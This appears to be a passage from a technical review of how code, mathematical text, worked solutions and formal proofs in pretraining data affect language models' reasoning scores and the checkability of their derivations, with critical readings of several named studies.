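Aryabumi and colleagues measure reasoning with eleven benchmarks, including tests of choosing the end of a story or working out what a pronoun refers to. These tasks are fairly remote from a derivation, since none is mathematical and all are scored on the accuracy of a short answer. To assess longer writing, they had another language model, Command R+, choose the better of two responses to each of 200 open-ended prompts. It tended to choose responses from models that had trained on code, but a response can be better without having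 steps that a checker could examine.

The programming tests come closer to measuring checkability, because an interpreter runs what the model writes. The average score was zero without any code in pretraining and rose steadily with the share of code. The model trained only on code scored 2.6 times as high as the model trained with 25 percent code. An interpreter can check a model's arithmetic only if the model has learned to write programs, so this ability is the most direct benefit of code for checkability in these experiments. The reasoning scores do not include it.

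Aryabumi and colleagues also tested whether the quality of the code matters. They replaced 10 percent of the tokens in a code-only run with a proprietary set of synthetic Python problems, which they describe as formally verified. Reasoning scores rose by 9 percent and programming scores by 44.9 percent. The set contains only 3.2 billion tokens, so filling a tenth of a 200-billion-token run means repeating it about six times.

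The experiment did not compare verified synthetic code with unverified synthetic code, so it does not show that checked training data produces better reasoning. The synthetic code was also cleaner than code from the web, and it consisted of Python problems, much like the programming tests. The gain in reasoning is relative to a weak model. If the baseline was as far below text-only training as the 100 percent code model in the earlier comparison, a model that improves on it by 9 percent is still about 11 percent below text-only training. When Aryabumi and colleagues put the synthetic code into a mixed run and continued training on text, the reasoning gain was only about 2 percent. They report the programming gain as 41 percent in the introduction and 35 percent in the results.

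### Formal output and balanced brackets

Petty and colleagues came closer to asking which kinds of output benefit from code in pretraining. For each data mixture, they trained five 374-million-parameter models from different random starting points, so they could distinguish a trend from chance variation between runs.

They fine-tuned the models to translate English sentences into logical formulas, a task called semantic parsing. In the simpler of two output formats, "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes

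`eat(agent = hedgehog, theme = *cake)`

where the asterisk stands for "the". The test sentences combine familiar parts in new ways. Some are lexical cases, such as "hedgehog" as a subject when the model has seen it only as an object. The harder structural cases put a familiar construction in a new position, such as a phrase like "on the mat" attached to a subject when in training it was always attached to an object.

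Accuracy on these tests generally rose with the share of code in both designs, most clearly on the structural cases in the simpler format. For those cases, a straight line fitted to the results rises by 14.7 points between 0 and 100 percent code in the fixed-budget design, and by 16.5 points in the additive design. The additive experiments cover only half that range, so the improvement observed there is nearer 8 points. The models with added code also beat text-only models trained on the same total amount of data on these cases, so extra training alone does not explain the gain. In the more complicated format, accuracy on structural cases stayed near zero regardless of the share of code.

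Code also improved multiple-choice arithmetic, and the benefit grew with the number of digits. With a fixed budget, accuracy peaked at 40 to 50 percent code and then tended to decline. In the additive design, accuracy rose modestly without declining, but that design did not test shares above 50 percent. It remains unclear whether very high shares of code harm arithmetic directly or only because they leave so little text.

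The results were worse when the output was ordinary language. One task was to turn active sentences into passive ones, so that "our vultures admired her walrus" becomes "her walrus was admired by our vultures". This requires the same kind of recombination as semantic parsing, but in both designs accuracy fell as the share of code rose. Text-only models with the same total training did better than the models with code. How much code helps a model recombine familiar parts therefore seems to depend on whether the output looks like code.

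Across the other tasks in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, the effects varied more as the share of code rose, with significant gains on the tasks that benefited most. On multiple-choice tasks with a fixed budget, the average change was not statistically significant. Petty and colleagues conclude that code tends to improve performance in aggregate, but this test does not support so strong a claim.

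Petty and colleagues found that more code in pretraining made almost no difference to how often a model's outputs had balanced brackets. They measured this because code contains many matched brackets, so learning to close brackets could have explained the better formulas. Earlier work had found that models of this kind often failed at semantic parsing because they wrote malformed expressions. The one clear increase was in the additive design, for structural cases in the simpler format, where the fitted line rose by 4.9 points between 0 and 100 percent code. In all other cases, the slope was close to zero or negative.

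A missing bracket lowers coverage, whereas a wrong formula with correct brackets lowers validity. For example, `eat(agent = *cake, theme = hedgehog)` is readable but wrongly means that the cake eats the hedgehog. The models trained on more code made fewer mistakes of this second kind but produced about as many readable formulas as those trained on less. If the same were true of derivations, more code would make the steps correct more often without making more of them checkable. An accuracy score could not distinguish this from the opposite effect, in which more steps are checkable but steps are correct no more often.

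The result is weaker evidence about how models write when no format is prescribed. Every model was fine-tuned for 10,000 steps on correctly formed examples, and all reached 100 percent accuracy on new sentences of the familiar types. Fine-tuning had evidently taught them the format, so pretraining could make little difference. To test whether code changes the form models use by default, researchers would have to give them problems without prescribing a format and measure coverage on what they write. None of the studies of code's share discussed here did this.

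### Removing pure code

Zhao and colleagues divided the data more finely and reached a much less favourable conclusion about code. They assembled a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens in seven categories: web pages, pure code, mixed code and text, mathematics, Wikipedia, books and multilingual text. They trained one model on everything and another without pure code, which they replaced by scaling up the other six categories, including mixed code and text, in proportion.

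The paper's main models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. The model trained with pure code averaged 14.38 percent lower on mathematics than the model trained without it. It scored 22.64 percent lower on the MATH benchmark and 71.53 percent lower on Minerva-Math, but 0.4 percent higher on the school problems in GSM8K.

Zhao and colleagues do not state whether these changes are relative or in percentage points, but they must be relative. A drop of 71.53 points would require the model without code to score at least 71.53 on Minerva-Math, and none of the smaller models for which they publish individual scores gets above 18.01. Adding code lowers the score of one of these smaller models on a 500-problem version of MATH from 33.6 to 26.4, a drop of 7.2 points. The relative drop is 21 percent, close to the figure for the main model.

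The smaller models support only part of the overall claim. Each cell gives the score with pure code, followed by the score without it:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH (500 problems) | Minerva-Math | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 experts | 54.6 / 56.5 | 26.4 / 33.6 | 9.9 / 13.6 | 10.2 / 9.3 |
| 16 experts | 46.4 / 49.7 | 24.0 / 27.0 | 9.9 / 13.2 | 14.2 / 10.8 |
| 5 billion parameters, no experts | 64.6 / 63.1 | 38.0 / 45.4 | 18.0 / 14.3 | 15.6 / 12.9 |
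| 1 billion parameters, no experts | 27.0 / 29.6 | 22.8 / 25.6 | 7.4 / 7.0 | 4.2 / 0.6 |

MATH scores are lower with pure code in all four models. OlympiadBench scores are higher in all four, but Zhao and colleagues report a 47.16 percent drop there for the main model and argue that code does the most harm on the hardest problems. The average score across all mathematics tests with individual scores falls by 0.9 to 2.1 points, or 3 to 6 percent. These figures use simple averages of the individual scores, which are more reliable than the published category averages. For example, the published programming averages for the 16-expert and 32-expert models are identical even though the underlying scores differ.

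Zhao and colleagues don't report the share of pure code in the corpus. They also don't report results from repeated runs, so a difference of a point or two may be chance. The models probably trained on far less than the corpus's 10 trillion tokens. The paper describes a run of 24,000 steps with 2,048 sequences per step, which would cover the whole corpus only if each sequence contained about 200,000 tokens. With sequences of about 8,000 tokens, the run would cover roughly 400 billion.

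Pure code has a large and much less doubtful effect on programming. On HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, the 32-expert model scored 47.0 with pure code and 17.7 without it, and the 1-billion-parameter model scored 24.4 with it and 2.4 without it. Both models scored above zero without pure code, unlike the text-only model that Aryabumi and colleagues tested, perhaps because notebooks and forum answers also contain programs. Pure code could therefore lower accuracy on written mathematics while making a model better at writing solutions that an interpreter can run. Zhao and colleagues measured the two skills separately but did not test whether the model could solve the mathematics problems by writing programs.

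### What counted as code, and what it replaced

The studies seem to disagree about whether code helps reasoning, but they did not add the same material or remove the same material.

| Study | What counted as code | What the code replaced | Result for mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Python files | Nothing, since the comparison was additive | Not tested |
| Aryabumi and colleagues | Source code, with markup such as HTML in some runs | General text | Not tested |
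| Petty and colleagues | Files from GitHub, including comments | Web pages, or nothing in the additive design | Arithmetic improved, up to a share of 40 to 50 percent with a fixed budget |
| Zhao and colleagues | Standalone programs without comments | Every other category, including mathematics and mixed code and text | Most scores fell |

Zhao and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how studies define code. Earlier studies counted markup and other mixed material as code, so the gains may have come from explanations and worked problems that happened to contain code. Their comparison keeps such documents in both models' training data and therefore measures only what standalone programs add. Aryabumi and colleagues, by contrast, removed both GitHub and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange from their text data, so their text-only model was trained on far less mixed material.

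Some results from Aryabumi and colleagues fit this explanation. In their code-only runs, replacing 15 percent of the code with notebooks, forum threads and discussions of software problems raised reasoning scores by 6.3 percent, and replacing 20 percent with markup raised them by 2.8 percent. Both changes lowered programming scores. But these models were trained without ordinary text, so any source with more English might have helped.

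Zhao and colleagues didn't directly test their claim that the mixed material accounts for the earlier gains, because they never trained a model without that material. They inferred it from what happened when they removed something else. The claim also fits the results of Petty and colleagues less well, since their code improved arithmetic even though it consisted of source files from GitHub rather than notebooks or forum pages. Petty and colleagues suggest that the comments in these files may matter, because a comment puts an English description next to the code that carries it out, but they didn't train a model without comments to test this.

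Another possible explanation, which doesn't depend on how code is defined, is the material that code replaces. Suppose a corpus is 20 percent pure code and 10 percent mathematics. If the code is removed and everything else is increased in proportion, mathematics rises to 12.5 percent, so the model without code trains on a quarter more mathematics. It could do better on MATH for that reason alone, even if code had no effect on mathematical ability. Zhao and colleagues accept that code reduces the budget for mathematics, and describe their result as a trade-off under a fixed budget. In the experiments of Petty and colleagues, code replaced general web pages, which contain little mathematics, so adding code removed less of it.

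Adding pure code while keeping the amount of mathematics and mixed documents constant would help to separate these explanations. If Zhao and colleagues did this and MATH scores still fell, that would mean code interferes with learning mathematics. If scores did not fall, that would mean the earlier loss came from the missing mathematics. The distinction matters for the claim that code itself helps or harms reasoning, but it may not matter much to a developer with a fixed budget, since the loss occurs either way.

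### Which properties of code matter

Pretraining a new model for every kind of code would be very expensive, so most work on the properties of code uses fine-tuning instead. The models in these studies were pretrained on large amounts of code, so the results show how a little more affects a model that can already program. The results may not apply to pretraining mixtures.

In the largest such study, *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), Waheed, Wu and colleagues collected 120,000 programming tasks with solutions in ten languages, damaged or rewrote the solutions in various ways, and fine-tuned a separate model on each version. They ran 3,331 experiments on models from five families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

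The first experiment compared four options: fine-tuning on code, on ordinary language, on an equal mixture of the two, and no fine-tuning. Either code or the mixture came out best on 86 percent of the tests of mathematics and code understanding, and on 64 percent of the tests in ordinary language. One of those two options would come out best about half the time by chance, so the 64 percent is only modest evidence of a benefit.

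Changes to the structure of the code, such as removing all the spaces and line breaks, did more harm than changes to its meaning, such as replacing informative variable names with `var_1` and `var_2`. The difference was largest in mathematics and programming. Waheed and colleagues also count pseudocode and flowcharts as changes to structure, but these often worked as well as runnable code on tests other than code generation. A numbered list of steps in plain English, with all symbols and code removed, generally did worst.

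This last result counts against the idea that code helps because it sets out a procedure step by step. The numbered lists kept the same steps in the same order, and a person could check them against the task, but they lacked the compact, regular layout of code. Solutions with misleading comments or with nonsense words in place of keywords also remained surprisingly useful, which led Waheed and colleagues to suggest that models exploit regular surface patterns in the text. If so, better scores after training on code need not mean that a model has learned to write valid steps.

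The study provides little evidence about checkable output. The fine-tuned models often failed to write programs that ran, so Waheed and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini grade the programs from 1 to 10 instead of executing them. A program that an interpreter would reject could still get a good grade.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Code Helps Different Tasks?*, used only Python solutions that had passed execution checks and grouped them by the kind of computation they perform, such as sorting, counting or dynamic programming (solving a problem by building on stored answers to smaller ones). They fine-tuned six models that already followed instructions on 1,706 examples from each of ten categories, and on a balanced mixture of all ten.

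The balanced mixture raised average question-answering scores by 0.6 to 2.9 points in all six models. It raised average mathematics scores in four models and programming scores in three. The baseline was each model before fine-tuning, so the results do not show whether the same amount of training on ordinary text would have helped as much.

No category of training example was best for everything. On medium-difficulty MATH problems, examples of general implementation work raised Llama 3.1's score by 7.6 points, while dynamic programming examples lowered it by 2.9. In the smaller Llama 3.2, implementation examples lowered the score by 1.9 points and dynamic programming examples raised it by 1.9. Correct, executable training examples can therefore raise or lower math scores, depending on the type of program and the model trained on it.

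Selecting code carefully may help more than adding a lot of it. Yu and colleagues cite Twist and colleagues (2026), who found that training on code within a chosen range of structural complexity could beat training on a broader range. In Yu and colleagues' own experiments, some combinations of two or three categories outperformed the whole collection with about a tenth to a seventh of the examples. But only 27 of 198 comparisons met their criteria for such a success, and they identified these after seeing the scores, without significance tests.

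## What changing the share of mathematics and worked solutions does

In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) added code without reducing the amount of mathematics, which comes close to the comparison missing from the later studies of code. They took a general model with 1.3 billion parameters and trained it further on 150 billion tokens of mathematics, mainly web pages. In some runs they also trained it on 400 billion tokens of code or general text, either before the mathematics or mixed in with it.

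| Further training | GSM8K, written | MATH, written | GSM8K, Python | MATH, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 3.0% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mathematics only | 20.5% | 13.1% | 11.4% | 6.5% |
| General text, then mathematics | 19.1% | 14.4% | 14.3% | 6.7% |
| Code, then mathematics | 21.9% | 15.3% | 17.4% | 9.4% |
| Code and mathematics mixed | 17.6% | 12.1% | 19.7% | 13.5% |

In the written tests, the model wrote out its steps in words. In the Python tests, it wrote a program whose output counted as its answer.

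Mixing in code lowered the scores for written solutions by 2.9 points on GSM8K and 1.0 on MATH, although the amount of mathematics stayed the same. So code can interfere with learning mathematics, at least in a model this small. Shao and colleagues suggest that their model lacked the capacity to absorb both at once. The order of the data may also matter, since code did not lower the scores when the model trained on code first and mathematics last.

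The model trained on a mixture of code and mathematics scored highest when solving problems with Python. It solved more GSM8K problems by writing programs than by writing prose, while the model trained only on mathematics did much better with prose. The mixture therefore changed which form of solution was more reliable, and programs have the advantage that an interpreter does the arithmetic. When training on mathematics followed training on code, the score on the HumanEval programming test fell from 25.0 to 12.2 percent. All these scores count correct results, and Shao and colleagues did not grade the written steps.

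### Research papers and rewritten web pages

The kind of mathematical text made a large difference. When Shao and colleagues trained the same small model for 150 billion tokens on either of two collections of research papers from the preprint server arXiv, its GSM8K score stayed at about 3 percent. Training for as long on OpenWebMath, a set of mathematical web pages, raised it to 11.5 percent. Repetition doesn't explain the gap, because the model went through the larger collection of papers (28.0 billion tokens) about five times and OpenWebMath (13.6 billion tokens) about eleven times.

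Papers didn't help with formal proofs either. Shao and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on code and trained it separately on 40 billion tokens from each collection of papers. They tested it on miniF2F, a set of formally stated competition problems, using the proof assistant Isabelle. Isabelle accepted the model's proofs for 21.7 percent of the test problems before this training, 16.4 percent after training on one collection, and 11.9 percent after training on the other. This evidence is unusually direct for a study of training data because Isabelle checked every formal step.

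These results apply to papers used on their own. Shao and colleagues did not test what papers add to other data, and they warn that larger models might benefit. They still made papers 10 percent of their main model's training data. A model trained on Proof-Pile-2, which has two parts papers to four parts web pages and one part mathematical code, scored 14.3 percent on GSM8K, higher than one trained on OpenWebMath alone.

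Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *DAVINCI-LLM* that papers full of careful arguments teach models little because experts write for other experts, so they compress steps and leave derivations implicit. To test a related idea, they had a large model, Qwen3-235B, rewrite mathematical text from web pages. They instructed it to remove noise, extract the key facts and put the material in logical order, without changing the length. With the same volume of training data, the rewritten text raised the MATH score from 38.0 to 45.0 percent and the GSM8K score from 64.1 to 65.4 percent.

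School problems usually need only a few steps in an obvious order, which may be why clearer text helped more on MATH. But the rewriting model could also have corrected errors or added missing steps from its own knowledge, despite its instructions. The benchmarks score only the answers, so the gain does not show whether models trained on the clearer text wrote clearer steps.

### Worked solutions from 0 to 100 percent

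Mathematical web pages contain explanations, exercises and complete solutions in unknown proportions. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the share of worked solutions directly in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*. They trained models with 150 million parameters on 10 billion tokens each, drawn from FineMath, a set of mathematical web pages, and from a set of problems with solutions in the MathLake collection.

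| Share of worked solutions | Passes through the solutions | Loss on GSM8K solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.785 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 1.613 |
| 20% | 7.2 | 1.608 |
| 30% | 10.8 | 1.674 |
| 50% | 18 | 1.768 |
| 60% | 22 | 1.817 |
| 80% | 29 | 2.148 |
| 100% | 36 | 7.513 |

A loss of 1.785 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 17 percent. At a loss of 1.608 the probability is 20 percent, and at 7.513 it is 0.05 percent. A modest share of worked solutions therefore improved the model's predictions, a half share brought almost no benefit, and solutions alone made its predictions far worse.

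This result is hard to interpret because Huang and colleagues had only 277 million tokens of worked solutions, so a higher share also meant more repetition. In the run without web text, the training loss fell to 0.2 while the loss on GSM8K rose throughout, a sign that the model was memorising its training set. The experiment can't show whether 100 percent is too high a share or 36 passes are too many. Repeating it with 10 billion tokens of distinct solutions would answer that question. Large enough collections exist, since one of the sources that Qin and colleagues used has 138 billion tokens.

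The choice of test also matters. After 36 passes through solutions written by a language model, a model may give very low probability to the wording of GSM8K's human-written reference solutions, even where the mathematics is the same. At lower shares, the test probably favours the worked solutions, which come from the OpenMathInstruct-2 dataset. Qin and colleagues describe that dataset as starting from questions in benchmarks such as GSM8K and MATH, so part of the improvement may come from familiarity with this kind of problem. Huang and colleagues did not have these models write solutions, so they had no steps to check.

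### A formula for single facts and chains

Huang and colleagues built a small artificial world to study why a mixture might do better than either source alone. It contains entities and relations, and each relation links every entity to exactly one entity, possibly itself. For example, "Ana's trainer is Ben" and "Ben's assessor is Cleo" are single facts. Answering "Start with Ana and follow trainer, then assessor" requires a chain of two steps, from Ana to Ben to Cleo.

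The model trains on single facts, where it predicts only the next entity, and on chains, where it predicts the entity at every step. All the facts appear singly, but Huang and colleagues withhold a fraction q of them from the chains. They test whether the model can use a withheld fact in a later step of a chain.

Let L be the number of steps in a chain, and let β be the weight on single facts in the training loss, so that chains have weight 1 − β. The best weight is approximately

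β = 1 / (2 − z + √(z² − z + 1)), where z = L(1 − q).

If half the facts are missing from the chains (q = 0.5), chains of two, four and six steps give z = 1, 2 and 3:

| Steps L | z | Calculation | Best weight on single facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 / (1 + √1) | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 / (0 + √3) | 0.58 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 / (−1 + √7) | 0.61 |

The formula comes from maximising β(1 − β)(β + (1 − β)/z), which is proportional to how much the error on withheld facts falls early in training. The model can learn a withheld fact only from single-fact examples, which gives the factor β, and it learns to pick the right relation at a later step only from chains, which gives the factor 1 − β. It learns to pick the right relation faster if it already knows the facts in the chains. Both kinds of example teach those facts, and the expression in brackets measures how well the model knows them.

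The best weight on single facts is higher when chains are longer. The chain loss is an average over L steps, so each fact in a long chain has less influence on training. Withholding more facts lowers the best weight, because the chains then contain fewer different facts and the model practises each one more often.

The proof needs strong assumptions. There are as many relations as entities, with exactly one relation leading from any entity to any other. The model is a simplified transformer with linear attention and a single number as its output. It trains on squared error from a particular starting point, using exact averages instead of samples. The result holds approximately when the number of entities, N, is large and training time is fixed. Under those conditions the reduction in error is proportional to 1/N⁴, so the formula describes a model that has barely begun to learn. The error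 measure supplies the correct previous entity at each step, so a mistake never carries over to the next one.

Ordinary transformers followed the predicted trends in most cases. Huang and colleagues trained a one-layer model on a world with 64 entities and 8 relations, and a model with 12 million parameters on English sentences about 32 people. Mixtures did better than either source alone, and the best mixture generally contained more single facts when chains were longer. There were some exceptions in the effect of withholding facts. A simple program could have checked every step of these chains, because each step has exactly one correct value, but Huang and colleagues report only the accuracy of the final answers.

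The connection to real mathematical text is weaker. The formula gives a weight between 1/3 and 2/3 for any z. If web text plays the role of single facts, the best mixture in the FineMath experiment had a weight of 0.8, outside that range. Web text is also a poor match for single facts because it contains derivations of its own.

Huang and colleagues looked for the same trends in real text by limiting how many different solutions the model could see, and by training separately on easier and harder problems. They found that the "optimal mixing ratio" rose with both the number of different solutions and difficulty, and they treat both results as support for the formula. The results support it only if the ratio means the share of web text. Elsewhere, they usually describe mixtures by the share of worked solutions. If they do so here, both results contradict the formula, though the first would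 have a simple explanation, since a larger set of solutions needs less repetition.

### Removing mathematics

Zhao and colleagues, whose experiments on removing code appear above, also trained models without the mathematics in their corpus. As before, they scaled up the other sources to fill the gap. Each cell gives the score with mathematics, followed by the score without it:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH (500 problems) | CruxEval |
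|---|---|---|---|
| 32 experts | 54.6 / 25.3 | 26.4 / 7.0 | 24.8 / 21.1 |
| 16 experts | 46.4 / 22.3 | 24.0 / 8.8 | 19.1 / 14.3 |
| 5 billion parameters, no experts | 64.6 / 44.3 | 38.0 / 11.6 | 35.9 / 34.9 |
| 1 billion parameters, no experts | 27.0 / 11.0 | 22.8 / 3.0 | 13.4 / 11.9 |

Without mathematics, the models lost between 31 and 59 percent of their GSM8K score and between 63 and 87 percent of their MATH score. Removing pure code changed these scores far less. A model can apparently learn much of what it needs for GSM8K's school problems from other text, but it needs mathematical text for MATH's competition problems. The experiment removed mathematical prose and worked solutions together, so it can't show which of them matters.

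The effect on programming is much less clear. CruxEval tests whether a model can work out what a short program does, which is related to writing a trace of the program's execution. Zhao and colleagues report that mathematics lowered their main model's score on this test by 17.3 percent and raised its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, by 11.3 percent. They say that the smaller models show the same overall pattern, but with mathematics all four scored higher on CruxEval and three of the four scored lower on LiveCodeBench. Only the main model's results therefore support the claims about programming.

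### Structured samples

Zhao and colleagues then changed the kind of mathematics while keeping its total share constant. They trained a simple text classifier to tell code from ordinary web text, with 200,000 samples of each, and used it to select mathematical documents that looked more like code. They replaced part of the ordinary mathematics with these documents, which they call cognitive scaffolds on the theory that visible intermediate structure supports learning.

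Average mathematics scores rose by 17.56 percent. Scores rose by 23.17 percent on MATH, 30.05 percent on College Math and 47.78 percent on OlympiadBench, but fell by 6.29 percent on GSM8K. Programming scores fell by only about 1 percent. Zhao and colleagues tried only one replacement ratio and do not claim that replacing more of the ordinary mathematics would help further.

The selected documents differ from the rest of the mathematics in several ways:

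| Feature | Ordinary mathematics | Selected documents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indentation | 0.0006 | 0.5446 | About 900 |
| Length | 531 | 2,821 | 5.3 |
| Density of symbols | 0.0363 | 0.0518 | 1.4 |
| Derivation steps | 3.37 | 4.41 | 1.3 |

If explicit steps explain the gain, it can't be because the model trained on more of them. The selected documents have 1.3 times as many steps but are 5.3 times as long, so they contain about a quarter as many steps for the same amount of text. Under a fixed budget for mathematics, the replacement therefore reduced the number of steps the model trained on. Each step comes with about four times as much text, which could mean that the documents explain their steps more fully or, equally, that they contain more text of other kinds.

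The selection method favours layout more directly than any other property. The classifier learned from code, and Zhao and colleagues had removed passages with indentation, Markdown or grouped operators from its examples of ordinary text. It could therefore work well by detecting layout and symbols, without detecting reasoning. The importance of layout would also fit the fine-tuning experiments of Waheed and colleagues, where removing spaces and line breaks from code did more harm than renaming variables.

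Longer documents may also contribute, but models can improve on difficult problems without them. Qin and colleagues asked for rewrites the same length as the original pages, and their gains were also much larger on MATH than on GSM8K. The rewriting changed both the order and the clarity of the text, so it is unclear whether changing the layout alone would have been enough.

The selected documents may also cover harder mathematics or come from different sources. Zhao and colleagues' corpus includes synthetic mathematics, and the one sample they print has the numbered headings typical of a model-written solution. If the classifier mostly found documents like this, the experiment compared worked solutions with mathematical prose, and layout served only to identify the solutions. Removing the indentation from the selected documents and training on them again would test whether layout matters.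 Comparing them with ordinary documents of the same length, topic and source would test the other explanations.

The printed sample shows why such documents might make a model's output easier to check. The problem is to find the integers n for which n² + n + 1 divides n⁵ + n² + 1. In the solution, d stands for n² + n + 1. Because n³ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by d, the condition can be reduced step by step until d must divide 2n + 1. Each reduction is on its own line, where a computer algebra system could check it. A model that imitated this form would write out more steps that could be checked, but Zhao and colleagues measured only the accuracy of their models' answers.

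### When to add worked solutions

A developer with few worked solutions has to decide whether to spread them across pretraining or save them for the end. Huang and colleagues tested this with runs of 10,000 steps. Worked solutions made up 20 percent of all tokens in every run, but the runs differed in how long the model trained on web text before the solutions started.

| Steps of web text first | Share of solutions afterwards | Loss on GSM8K solutions |
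|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1.744 |
| 2,000 | 25% | 1.754 |
| 4,000 | 33% | 1.771 |
| 6,000 | 50% | 1.853 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 2.411 |

Huang and colleagues recommend adding reasoning data from the beginning, but waiting until 40 percent of the way through training raised the loss by only 0.027. The large increase came when the last fifth of training contained only solutions, so the absence of web text may explain it more than the delay does. The run with solutions from the start ended with a loss of 1.744, while the run with the same 20 percent share in the earlier experiment reached 1.608. Something else in the training set-up evidently had a larger effect than most of the delays, so small differences should be interpreted with caution.

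*Front-Loading Reasoning* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2025) also found a benefit from starting early, in much larger models. The study trained models with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. One model was trained only on a general corpus that already contained mathematics and code. For the others, questions with reasoned answers replaced 20 percent of that corpus. Straight after pretraining, the best results came from a large and varied set of these questions, 56 percent of it mathematics, which improved mathematics scores by 28.4 percent. After all the models had gone through the same later training, the advantage of early reasoning data grew to 19 percent on the hardest benchmarks.

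Akter and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can't make up for a lack of reasoning data in pretraining, even with more examples. But their standard comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the models with early reasoning data also saw far more of it in total. Reasoning data made up 20 percent of their pretraining, or 200 billion tokens. The fine-tuning stage used 4.8 million examples of at most about 32,000 tokens each, which is no more than 160 billion tokens and probably much less.

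Akter and colleagues also conclude that variety matters more than quality in pretraining, because a small set of carefully selected long solutions gave only a modest improvement. Repetition may explain some of this. The small set had only 1.2 million examples to fill the same 200 billion tokens. If the examples averaged 8,000 tokens, the model went through them about 20 times, while the varied set was large enough to need no repetition. Adding the selected solutions to the varied set made little difference at first but gave a further 4 percent gain after fine-tuning. The researchers measured only accuracy at every stage, so it is unknown whether any of these gains came with more valid steps.

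Qin and colleagues added questions and answers later in training and in far higher shares. They first trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion tokens of web text, code and science. Over the next 2 trillion tokens, questions and answers made up 30 percent of the data and then 70 percent, and the MATH score rose from 22.0 to 62.8 percent. Before this change, they had tried raising the shares of code and science again, with little effect. The form of the data seems to have mattered as well as its subject, although better data and the additional 2 trillion tokens of training also contributed.

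In Qin and colleagues' work, general ability did not collapse at a share of 70 percent, whereas Huang and colleagues' small models did worse with 60 percent worked solutions than with none. Qin and colleagues used much more varied data, which also included code and general knowledge, and repeated it only about four times on average. Their final model beat the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 by 23 points on MATH but was 4 points behind on GSM8K. Some of the training questions were derived from MATH, so familiarity with its style may have helped.

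Qin and colleagues filtered several sets of worked solutions by checking the final answer. This filter keeps any solution that reaches the right answer through an invalid step, as many competition solutions in ProcessBench did. A large share of worked solutions in the training data may therefore teach a model to lay out its steps but also give it invalid steps to imitate.

Most of these studies don't describe the form of a model's output. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence in *OctoThinker*, where they examined what their models wrote. They mid-trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on 20 billion tokens of different mathematical data, and then applied reinforcement learning. Without mid-training, the model typically began its response with an empty answer box and repeated itself until it reached the length limit, so the response contained no derivation to check.

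After mid-training on FineMath-4plus, responses still began with an empty box, followed by repeated "Solution" statements. After mid-training on MegaMath-Web-Pro, reinforcement learning produced large gains in accuracy. Both sets consist of mathematical web pages, but Qin and colleagues explain that a language model had rewritten the second into a more logical form. The contrast suggests that clearer prose can help a model produce usable derivations even without added worked solutions. However, the makers of the two sets also chose their pages differently, so rewriting may not be the only cause.

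Wang and colleagues next replaced 10 percent of the web text with worked solutions. Short solutions brought no improvement after reinforcement learning until the team also added a 1 percent share of instruction-following data. Long solutions, which can include second thoughts and changes of approach, improved accuracy substantially but made training unstable, with sudden drops in accuracy and sharp increases in response length. The models trained on long solutions could write responses of up to 8,192 tokens, twice the limit for the other models, which may account for part of their advantage.

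Wang and colleagues measured accuracy and the length of correct responses, but neither measure shows whether the steps are valid. A longer response may contain more explicit steps, more failed attempts or more repetition, which a checker would treat very differently. A reader would have to examine the responses to tell which had increased.

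## What formal proofs, execution traces and artificial languages add

Filtering worked solutions by their final answers lets invalid steps through. Training text such as formal proofs, recordings of programs as they run, and strings generated by fixed rules offers a stronger guarantee, because a program can check every line. Such text contains almost no invalid steps, but a model trained on it may still produce them when it writes in ordinary language.

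### Formal proofs

People have written few formal proofs compared with the amount of text used in pretraining. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, has roughly 2 million lines. At 20 tokens a line, that is about 40 million tokens, or less than 0.001 percent of the 5.9 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining. Isabelle's public archive is larger, at several million lines, but still tiny next to a web corpus.

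Developers therefore produce more proofs by machine. A language model translates a theorem from ordinary language into Lean, a prover searches for a proof, and Lean's kernel rejects failed attempts. This process favours theorems that the prover can already prove. It also keeps mistranslated theorems if they are provable, since the kernel checks the proof only against the formal statement.

Llemma, an open mathematical model from 2023, was an early attempt to include formal proofs in large-scale training. Its developers trained Meta's Code Llama further on Proof-Pile-2, whose code portion includes proofs in Lean, Isabelle and Coq. According to scores collected in *MathCoder 2* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), this raised accuracy from 6.7 to 18.0 percent on MATH and from 14.6 to 36.4 percent on GSM8K. But Proof-Pile-2 consists mostly of web pages and research papers, so the gain can't be credited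 to the proofs.

Lu and colleagues also trained a 1.3-billion-parameter coding model on Proof-Pile-2, and separately on OpenWebMath, the web portion of the same corpus. GSM8K accuracy was 11.2 percent with both, and MATH accuracy was 9.2 percent with the full corpus and 9.4 percent with web pages alone. The full corpus did better on a set of SAT questions, at 50.0 percent against 31.3. The SAT scores are all multiples of 1/32, so the set probably had 32 questions and the difference was six of them. Shao and colleagues, using a different base model, found that Proof-Pile-2 was somewhat better than OpenWebMath on GSM8K. Neither comparison isolates the effect of formal proofs, because the full corpus also adds papers and ordinary code.

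Specialised provers are also weak evidence about pretraining. The large version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025) started from a general-purpose model. DeepSeek added formal proofs in later training and used Lean to check the model's attempts. Even if a prover built this way becomes very good at Lean, that doesn't show what effect formal proofs would have had in pretraining, or whether the model's prose improved.

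The comparisons above change several sources at once and score only final answers, so they don't show whether formal proofs make informal derivations more valid. To test that, researchers would have to train one model on a corpus that contains formal proofs and another on the same corpus with some of those proofs replaced by an equal amount of informal mathematics, then have experts grade the steps each model writes in prose.

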